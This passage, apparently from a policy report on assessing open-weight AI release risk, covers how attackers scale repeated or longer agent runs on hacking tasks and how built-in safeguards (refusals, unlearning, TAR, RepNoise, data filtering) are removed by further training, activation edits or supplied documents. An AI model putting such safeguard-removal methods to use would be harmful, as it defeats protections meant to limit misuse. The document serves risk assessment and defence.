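### Voting and choosing among answers

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt worked, so it reflects what an attacker could achieve only if they can tell which attempt that was. An attacker who can't tell can use majority voting, which means running the model $k$ times and taking the most common answer. This helps only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often. On a task where the model is right 2% of the time and usually makes the same mistake, voting over 100 attempts will almost always return the mistake, even though at least one attempt is probably right.

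In best-of-several sampling, a judge, often the model itself, picks the most promising of several attempts. The resulting success rate cannot exceed pass@k, the rate at which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and how close it gets depends on how well the judge chooses.

Wallace and colleagues tried both methods on gpt-oss. Voting did not improve the model's score on their multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge, which suggests that its errors there were consistent rather than random. They reported voting on no other biology test, and the method is hard to apply to long written answers. METR had asked for plots of performance against inference-time compute in both biology and cybersecurity. It counted the request as met based on the voting plot alone, although the published study also has curves for hacking.

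On the hacking challenges, letting the model choose among several possible next steps improved results by at most four percentage points. An agent won't gain much from extra options if it can't tell which ones are promising.

Plain repetition looked more useful, though only at large numbers. Wallace and colleagues' estimate of several hundred attempts per task was, more precisely, 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Nobody ran that many. The researchers fitted a curve to a smaller number and extended it, using the formula

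$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ allows for attempts that resemble one another. If $\alpha$ is below 1, each further attempt adds less than it would if the attempts were independent.

The formula approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, so it assumes that the model could solve every challenge given enough tries. If 30% of the challenges were beyond the model, it would never reach 75%, however many attempts it made. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failing, and a sensible attacker would change approach. The figure of 367 is best read as "probably hundreds" for one model in 2025.

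### What a fixed budget buys

An attacker who spends money on repeated attempts has less to spend on other ways of improving a model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods under the same budget of eight hours on one H100 accelerator, which costs under $36. The attacker gets no outside help, so all improvement has to come from the model's own attempts and from knowing whether they worked.

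The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, from 2024, and the main test was 36 hacking puzzles written for high-school students. Before any changes, a single attempt succeeded 58% of the time. The attacker could repeat attempts, allow more steps in each, have the model rewrite its instructions after a failure, train it on its own successes, or have it redesign the workflow around it. The best option raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least 81%.

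Rewriting the instructions after each attempt worked best, ahead of plain repetition. It takes only one extra request to the model per attempt, in which the model reviews what went wrong and adds advice for the next try. Pass@k from independent attempts therefore understates what an attacker could do, since even this simple form of learning improves results.

Training the model on its own successes raised single-attempt scores, but with longer training the solutions became more alike, and scores over many attempts fell. A tester who chooses the altered version with the best single-attempt score may therefore be choosing the wrong one for assessing what a patient attacker could do.

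The exact gain is uncertain because it amounts to only eight or nine puzzles out of 36, and because Wei and colleagues chose the best setting for each method using the same puzzles on which they report the result, which tends to inflate the gain. Their budget was also very small. The main lesson is that a test is closer to what an attacker would do when testers fix the attacker's budget and look for the best way to use it than when they fix the number of attempts.

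### Longer runs

Until recently, longer runs seldom helped much, because agents lost track of what they were doing or repeated the same command. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that models released from November 2025 onward could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

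At 50 million tokens, a run cost around $10 on average and under $60 at most, so even a hobbyist could afford a few. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success first falls as the token budget grows, because very short runs hardly ever succeed, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed.

An attacker would not always choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. Suppose, as an illustration, that a $10 run succeeds 30% of the time and a $40 run succeeds 40% of the time, so the average cost per success is about $33 for the shorter runs and $100 for the longer ones. A criminal with thousands of possible targets would choose the shorter runs and abandon the hard cases. Someone who wants one particular target might pay for the longer runs, and if only a long run can succeed against that target, the cost per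 success on other tasks doesn't matter to them.

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. At an 80% success rate, the leading models could complete hacking tasks of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

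The clearest example is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs and also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier version had failed to complete.

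The two open-weight models that UK AISI tested for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) did not get nearly as far. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model from February up to step 11, then stalled despite having 100 million tokens to use. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. This matters to an assessor because an attacker might fix the second problem with a better scaffold. At the developers' advertised prices, each GLM-5.2 run cost about $46 and each run of the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. Newer open-weight models have come out since.

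### One long run or many short ones

An attacker with a fixed budget can use it for one long run or several shorter ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 50% | 78% |
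| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 42% | 61% |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | 66% | 72% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 67% | 70% |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 63% | 65% |

Restarting helped a lot on questions the model answered without tools, but much less on tasks it had to work through step by step. On the last three benchmarks, splitting the budget across ten runs beat spending it all on one only near the largest budgets, because a run that is too short fails no matter how often the attacker repeats it. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and a few did worse. This comparison did not include the hacking tests, but they resemble the command-line tasks more than the medical questions.

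Extending a run eventually helps less than starting new ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems up to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten equally good attempts will beat one more such attempt ten times out of eleven. All four systems kept improving, but by the largest token budgets they were improving more slowly than independent attempts would. At that point, an attacker who can recognise the best result would gain more by spending any further money on fresh attempts.

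### When extra attempts help an attacker

Extra attempts help an attacker most when they can see immediately which one worked, nobody notices the failures, and another try takes little time or money. Three kinds of misuse differ on all of these conditions.

| | Searching copied code for flaws | Attacking a live network | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising success | Usually immediate, for example when the program crashes | Usually clear once the attacker has access | Often takes days or weeks |
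| Who notices a failure | Nobody | Possibly the defenders | Usually nobody, though buying more materials may attract attention |
| Cost of another attempt | Computing time | Computing time and the risk of losing access | Materials, equipment and skilled labour |

A short calculation shows how much visibility matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $v$ of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

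$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,v}$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 2% and failures are never detected, the attacker will eventually succeed. If one failure in a hundred raises the alarm and ends the attack, the chance of eventual success is 67%. It is 17% if one failure in ten raises the alarm, and 2% if every failure does, because the attacker then gets only one attempt. Wei and colleagues therefore use the single-attempt success rate to score attacks on targets that can't be reset, and use pass@k only where the attacker can start again from the same position.

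UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Long runs on them show what a model could do against a poorly defended company, but probably overstate what it could do against one that monitors its network. No defender can notice an offline code search, so even a success rate below 1% may be dangerous for that task.

The same formula covers attackers who can't reliably recognise success. Let $v$ be the chance that the attacker's check accepts a failed answer. The formula then gives the chance that the first answer they accept is a good one. With $p$ at 2% and a check that accepts one failed answer in ten, that chance is again 17%. For a given $p$, the attacker can raise it only with a better check, not with more attempts.

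In laboratory work, the main difficulty is finding out which attempts succeed. A model can write a hundred versions of a protocol overnight, but somebody has to test them, and if each trial takes a month, fifty trials take over four years. Pass@k on written biology questions would therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice, who is poorly placed to pick the right answer out of a hundred. UK AISI also expects that gains from longer runs may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or noisy, although its evidence comes from medical questions, not laboratories. On those questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that models without feedback often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

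This doesn't rule out gains in biology. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge could recover much of what was lost on some benchmarks. Software can also score parts of some design tasks. Assessors should separate the parts of a biological task that a computer can check from those that only an experiment can check, and allow many attempts only on the first kind.

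Defenders can also spend more on computation, but it may help them less than it helps attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on hacking challenges rose steadily with the money allowed per attempt, whereas the strongest models nearly reached their best scores at investigating intrusions within about 20 tool calls. The comparison uses only one benchmark for each side, and the defensive scores may have levelled off early partly because the models had memorised answers.

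### Stating the budget and the shape of the curve

An agent's test score is hard to interpret without knowing the limits it was tested under. In an example from UK AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. A report should give the limits on tokens, steps, time and money for each run, the number of runs per task, and whether the model could submit several answers or learn which were right. Telling the model whether an answer was right is fair if a real attacker would have a similar check, such as testing an exploit on their own copy of a program.

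As with malicious fine-tuning, the report should also plot the score against the budget and say whether the curve had flattened. McFadyen and colleagues offer a working definition. If $y(B)$ is the score in percentage points at budget $B$, and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget tested, the slope at the end of the curve is

$$g = \frac{y(B_{\max})-y(B_{\max}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

A curve counts as flat here when $g$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On UK AISI's hacking challenges, the curves for all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five were still rising at 100 million. The other two were flat, one because the oldest model had got stuck early and the other because the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview, had completed most of the steps.

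This standard is strict and noisy. A slope of 1 means the last doubling of the budget added only 0.3 points. With 71 challenges and five runs of each, that is about one of the 355 runs, so two late successes are enough to make a curve count as rising. Testers should report the number of late successes along with the slope. They should also check why the unsuccessful runs ended, since a time limit or step cap can flatten a curve just as a lack of ability can.

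If the curve is still rising when the testing budget runs out, testers should report the score as a lower bound. They can then extend the curve to the budget in the attacker profile. In UK AISI's example, the score rises by about 5.4 points with each doubling of the token budget, so 200 million tokens would give roughly 41%. This assumes a constant slope, which *When Agents Slow Down* gives some reason to doubt at large budgets, but it is a better estimate for a well-funded attacker than the last measured score. The estimate also needs a date, because token prices keep falling and the same $10,000 will pay for longer runs next year.

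## Crediting safeguards that are built into the weights

An attacker can delete a separate filter in seconds, but has to train or edit away a safeguard that is part of the weights. Developers who publish a model may therefore argue that its built-in safeguards lower the risk. An assessor should credit each safeguard according to how much work it takes to remove. Some can be removed with a few minutes of training, while others may require a dataset that costs tens of thousands of dollars to assemble.

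### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

| Safeguard | What the developer does | What the model still knows |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Everything it learned |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject | Usually most of it, in a form that is harder to reach |
| Tamper-resistant training | Simulates an attacker's further training and adjusts the weights so that it fails | Whatever the refusals or unlearning left in place |
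| Training-data filtering | Removes hazardous documents before training | What got past the filter, or what the model can infer from other material |

Refusals deserve no credit against anyone who holds the weights. OpenAI trained them out of gpt-oss almost completely without harming its abilities.

Unlearning looks stronger, because the model answers as if it had never been trained on the subject. Many unlearning methods scramble the model's internal activations when a hazardous topic comes up. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text are unrelated to the original ones, while its activations on ordinary text change little.

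Training a protected model on harmless text can show whether the hazardous knowledge is gone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The articles could not have taught the model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites a case where ten unrelated examples were enough.

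### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the effort an attacker needs to restore a suppressed capability. Let $w(t)$ be the work that a tampering method $t$ takes, $m_t$ the altered model it produces, and $h^*$ the level of harmful capability that matters. The resistance is then

$$\rho = \min\{\, w(t) : h(m_t) \ge h^* \,\}$$

Testers can try only some set $X$ of methods. The least effort with which they succeed, $\rho_X$, can't be lower than $\rho$, the least effort needed across all methods, because an untried method may need less. A resistance test therefore gives an upper bound on the model's protection, whereas a capability test gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, so less thorough testing makes a model look safer in both cases.

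Researchers report the work in training steps, examples, tokens, computing time or money. Steps are the most common unit and probably the least informative, because testers choose how many texts the model sees in each step. A thousand steps with 64 texts each use four times as much data as a thousand steps with 16.

The number of steps in an attack is also a poor measure of the resources it requires. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

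The altered model also has to remain useful to the attacker, so *TamperBench* counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

Two defences from 2024, TAR and RepNoise, show how misleading a resistance figure can be. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which combined unlearning with simulated attacks during training. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of further training. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Both defences protected small Llama models that are now long out of date.

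Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the developers' own tests on the published models. For RepNoise, they used the same code, data and settings, and only shuffled the training examples differently in each of five runs. At two of the settings, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as the original, undefended Llama model. TAR also failed when they varied the randomness in the attack. Using different software for the same training, or slightly rewording the test prompt, could also change the results drastically.

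If an attack breaks a defence in 30% of runs, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing the defence hold. The chance that it holds in all of five runs is 17%. An attacker can keep rerunning the attack and use the best result.

TamperBench ran this kind of search systematically. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and tried 40 configurations of each. It scored the answers from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, including five with published defences such as TAR, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while largely preserving the model's general abilities. This fits Casper and colleagues' finding that no defence added after the main training has lasted beyond several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked it. They add that methods which survive repeated rounds of further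 training tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

An attacker may not need to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources than training requires, so resistance to further training is only part of tamper resistance.

### Filtering the training data

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed in which documents the researchers had removed from the training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of filtering far better than comparing commercial models could.

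The researchers used a language model to compile a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these keywords, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version added a second program in the final stage to classify which flagged documents were hazardous, and it removed only about 5% of the documents in that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

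O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that Che and colleagues used in their tampering experiments. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version, well above chance, so a tampered model can seem to recover knowledge when it has only learned a shortcut like this. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss on general tests.

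The researchers then trained the models on the biology documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models were substantially resistant throughout, and the researchers estimated that they were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores either, as one would expect if the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

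This is the best published result for a built-in safeguard, but the attack took only 17 hours on two accelerators. That would cost about $100 at the rental price assumed earlier, $3 an hour for each accelerator. The cost of computing power would therefore not stop an attacker from training for longer.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data may be the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for truly hazardous material, which might take more expertise to assemble. However, only one team has to do this work, because it can then share the data or the retrained model. Nobody has established how good the data would have to be.

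These results also call for caution because the models were small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers who built the defence also ran the attacks, and such results can change when other people run the tests, as happened with RepNoise and TAR. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so its high opinion of data curation isn't independent evidence. However, AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* cites Anthropic research in which filtering also reduced harmful capabilities and preserved useful ones.

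Filtering training data works better for some kinds of harm than others. In studies, removing toxic text did not consistently make models harder to adapt for harmful use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models can learn to be rude or comply with harmful requests from very little data because neither requires precise knowledge. Scientific facts are more specific and come from a small share of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

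### Giving the model the missing text

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. They asked the questions both "closed-book", with no help, and "open-book", with the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, where each summary contained the answer.

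Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the prompt contained the answer, but further training removed this protection. Combining further training with these open-book prompts overcame every defence the researchers tested.

Any test of filtering therefore has to include retrieval, because a closed-book test measures only what the model remembers. To see what filtering achieves, testers should give the same tools and documents to a filtered model $m_f$ and an otherwise identical unfiltered model $m_u$, and measure

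$$h(m_u, \text{retrieval}) - h(m_f, \text{retrieval})$$

If this difference is close to zero, filtering deserves no credit on that task, however ignorant the model looks without its tools.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if hazardous information is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. That argument holds for simple facts but is less convincing for a novice with a stack of technical papers, who may need the model to explain them, compare them and apply them to a particular problem.

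A better defence of filtering is that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may be bad at searching for it. Human experts find more on the web than novices do because they know what to look for and can recognise a poor source. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models but know of no direct test on large ones. The open-book test couldn't show this because it gave the model the right passage. The test probably overstates what a filtered model could find for itself, though not what it could do for an attacker who already has the papers. Testers should try both conditions, one where the model has to search and one where it is given the papers.

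The problem is likely to be worse for frontier models than for the small ones in this experiment, because frontier models can take in more text and learn more from it. The Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework warns that when a model is good at learning from prompts, users can use them to reintroduce removed knowledge.

### Why OpenAI saw no effect in gpt-oss

OpenAI also limited the biology that gpt-oss learned, but the result was much less encouraging. It reused the hazardous-material filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with about the same general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They removed the refusals from both models. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology than its general ability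 would predict, but it did about as well as predicted.

The results most likely differ from those of Deep Ignorance because halving a dataset is much weaker than removing it. Suppose a fact appears in $n$ documents and a filter removes each one independently with probability $d$. The chance that no copy is left is $d^n$. For a fact that appears in five documents, this is 3% if the developer removes half of them at random, but 95% if a filter catches 99% of them. Even the 99% filter would remove every copy of a fact that appears in 100 documents only 37% of the time. The formula understates the effect of filtering because a model doesn't learn every fact it reads only once, but it shows why removing half the documents may do almost nothing.

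The comparison was also weaker because the two OpenAI models differed in more than their biology data, and those other differences could hide a modest effect. If o4-mini also had the older hazard filters, the comparison measures only the effect of halving the biology data, not the effect of the filters.

Larger models may also need stricter filtering, because they can learn a fact from fewer examples and work out more from general biology. Casper and colleagues regard this as an open question. They also report that filtering only niche scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards. One plausible reason is that a model that knows the surrounding field has little left to learn.

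Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains, and that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology text might not make quick gains either. They inferred the second point from the comparison and did not test it by adding the text back.

None of this shows that thorough filtering would fail at the scale of gpt-oss. To find out, a developer would have to train two large models that differ only in filtering, which is expensive, and then attack both. Until someone does, a developer's claim to have "filtered hazardous data" deserves little credit unless the developer specifies what it removed and how well the filter worked. According to the UK AI Security Institute, developers that have mentioned such filtering have not published these details.

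### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge is specific, rare and easy to separate from useful knowledge. Some biological knowledge meets these conditions fairly well, since a model can help with most medical and scientific questions without knowing in detail how to enhance a pathogen.

Hacking skill is mostly programming skill. Repairing a flaw requires finding and understanding it, as an attacker would, and often showing that it can be exploited. A developer could remove collections of working attack code from the training data, but a model trained on ordinary software and security advice would still learn most of what it needs to write its own. Removing that material too would make the model worse at programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of a conflict between safety and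 commercial aims.

Missing facts weren't what held gpt-oss back on hacking tasks, either, and no set of documents accounts for its trouble with long tasks.

Missing training data is also easier for an attacker to replace in hacking than in biology, where experts have to write or check it. An attacker can train a model on its own successful hacking attempts, as the simulated attacker in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* did. The difficulty of replacing filtered data may protect a model against misuse in biology, but it is a much weaker safeguard against hacking.

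### How much credit to give

A sensible rule is to count a safeguard only up to the attacker effort it has been shown to withstand. If $W$ is that effort and $b$ is what the attacker in the profile can spend, the assessor should use

$$\text{capability for budget } b = \begin{cases} \text{result with the safeguard in place} & \text{if } b < W \\ \text{result with the safeguard defeated} & \text{if } b \ge W \end{cases}$$

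Security engineers already rate safes against specified attacks, as Qi and colleagues point out. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. A rating for a model should likewise specify the kinds of tampering, the data and the amount of training used in the tests, and whether the testers allowed retrieval.

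Suppose a developer releases a large model with filtering as good as that in Deep Ignorance, and independent testers confirm the result. An ordinary user who can't train the model could still give it documents, so the filter should get credit only for tasks where documents don't make up for the missing knowledge. An attacker with a skilled developer's abilities could easily pay for the computation but might lack the data, so the credit depends on whether suitable data are publicly available. OpenAI's assumed attacker, with a budget of over a million dollars, could afford several datasets as expensive as WMDP. Against that attacker the filter should get no credit, unless testers have shown that it withstands training on data of that quality.

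Weak safeguards still deter some casual users, and an assessor can count this effect for people who use the model as released. But $W$ falls to zero for anyone who can run a published copy without the safeguard.

The value of $W$ should also be based on tests by people who tried hard to break the safeguard, ideally people who did not build it. If only the developer has tested it, the assessor should use a lower figure than the developer reports. How much lower is a matter of judgement, but reshuffling the training data was enough to make the RepNoise result fail.

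## Turning capability scores into an estimate of risk

The risk from releasing a model depends on the capabilities that tests measure, but also on how many people would try to cause harm with it, what they could do without it, and how much damage a successful attack would cause. A model that scores 90% on a biology test might add almost no risk if would-be attackers get stuck on a laboratory step that it can't help with, while one that scores 40% on a hacking test might add a lot if thousands of criminals can use it every day.

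A simple formula separates these quantities. For each type of attacker $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of attempts in a year, $s_i$ the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, $s_i'$ the chance with it, and $H_i$ the harm from one success. The harm that the model adds in a year is then

$$\sum_i n_i\,(s_i' - s_i)\,H_i$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that novices make 1,000 attempts a year and the model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. On average, one attempt a year would succeed without the model and three with it, so the model adds two successes. If its developer offers it only through an API whose safeguards block 95% of this improvement, the model adds 0.1 successes a year.

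A few skilled attackers can matter more than many novices. If experts make only 20 attempts and the model raises their chance of success from 10% to 15%, it adds one success on average. If an expert's success does ten times as much harm as a novice's, the experts account for most of the added harm.

The model may also lead more people to try. If the novices' attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and each has a 0.3% chance of success, 4.5 will succeed on average, 3.5 more than without the model.

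Nobody has good estimates of the number of attempts, the change in their chance of success or the harm. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The formula is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. Using it, two people may find that they agree about a model's abilities but disagree about how many people want to misuse it.

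Test scores are evidence mainly about $s_i'$, and that evidence is indirect. If an attack needs five independent steps and the model doubles the chance of completing one of them, the overall chance of success also doubles. But if attackers already complete that step 95% of the time, even perfect help with it raises the overall chance by only about 5%. A large benchmark gain may therefore correspond to little added risk if the benchmark measures something attackers already find easy.

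### What trials with people have found

The most direct way to measure the improvement from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, which researchers call uplift, is to give a model to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a working laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

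The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the web (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

However, the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

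Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without them, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

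For the hypothetical novices who start with a 0.1% chance of success, a factor of 1.4 would mean about 0.4 extra successes in 1,000 attempts, with a range from 0.3 fewer to 1.6 more. This calculation shows how much uncertainty remains. It doesn't forecast real attacks, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project.

The trial also helps explain why high scores on written tests don't translate directly into laboratory success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one task, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

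Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, so these filters can't explain the small effect, but they didn't alter the weights. The trial is good evidence that novices with four hours of training in using chatbots didn't gain much from the models of mid-2025. It can't show what they would have achieved with a model retrained for biology, a scaffold built for laboratory work or a model from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also measured the effect on the average novice, whereas the most capable few would probably account for most successful attacks.

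A trial in cybersecurity had broadly similar results. RAND ran it for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants and closed models from 2025. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed three simulated attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills.

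Novices gained most at the start of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues attribute this to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. If AI has the same effect outside a trial, it could increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

Refusals affected this trial more directly. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using an open-weight model altered to remove refusals wouldn't lose time on these follow-ups, so the trial probably understates how much the same models would help without refusals.

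### Marginal and absolute risk

Both trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't. But attackers will have access to some AI models whatever any one developer decides, so a developer considering a release also needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk its own model would add. The absolute risk is the total risk from attackers who have the model, including harm they could have caused by other means.

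*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The table applies them to one of the paper's examples, using AI to find software flaws.

| Step | What the assessor has to establish | The answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would cause the harm, how, and with what resources | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
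| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What protects people now | Several layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of attackers using them successfully for this |
| Ease of defence | How well society could respond to the added risk | Defenders can use AI to find flaws and detect attacks |
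| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this example was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had already caused documented harm and good defences were hard to find. The method is useful because it makes an assessor look at the whole route to harm. Safer software or better screening of synthetic DNA orders might reduce the risk more than any change to the model.

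The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date because the open-weight model GLM 5.3 can turn published security fixes into working exploits. The assumption in the last row also needs to be rechecked. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't compare risks with benefits and can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

The US government's 2024 NTIA report on open-weight models uses a stricter definition. A risk from powerful models with public weights counts as marginal only if it is greater than each of three others: the risk from powerful closed models, the risk from other technologies (such as search engines and smaller models), and the risk from weights that are already public.

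This definition keeps governments from blaming open-weight models for dangers that exist anyway, but it can leave large dangers out of the assessment. If closed and open-weight models both give attackers the same serious help, neither the help nor the resulting harm counts as marginal. NTIA therefore adds that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another. It also notes that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for keeping a model closed may emerge only after its release.

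### Choosing a baseline

A marginal risk estimate depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what attackers would use if the developer didn't release the model. Suppose again that the new model gives novices a 0.3% chance of success. The risk the new model adds varies widely with the alternative, if we use illustrative numbers for each one.

| What attackers would use otherwise | Their chance of success with it | Extra successes from the new model in 1,000 attempts |
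|---|---|---|
| The web alone | 0.10% | 2 |
| A closed model, through jailbreaks | 0.20% | 1 |
| The best existing open-weight model, altered | 0.25% | 0.5 |

Leaving out the baseline makes almost any knowledgeable model look dangerous. In a summary of their paper for the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and colleagues criticise an MIT study for not comparing the risks of open models with those of closed models or web search. A developer that compares its model only with the web will also overstate what the release adds if attackers already have something better.

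Assessors should use the best alternative that each type of attacker could actually reach. If $B_i$ is the set of alternatives available to attacker type $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is their chance of success with alternative $j$, the baseline is

$$s_i = \max_{j \in B_i} s_{ij}$$

This will differ between attackers. A novice may not know how to jailbreak a closed model but can download an open-weight model whose refusals someone else has removed. A state may have experts who are better than either model.

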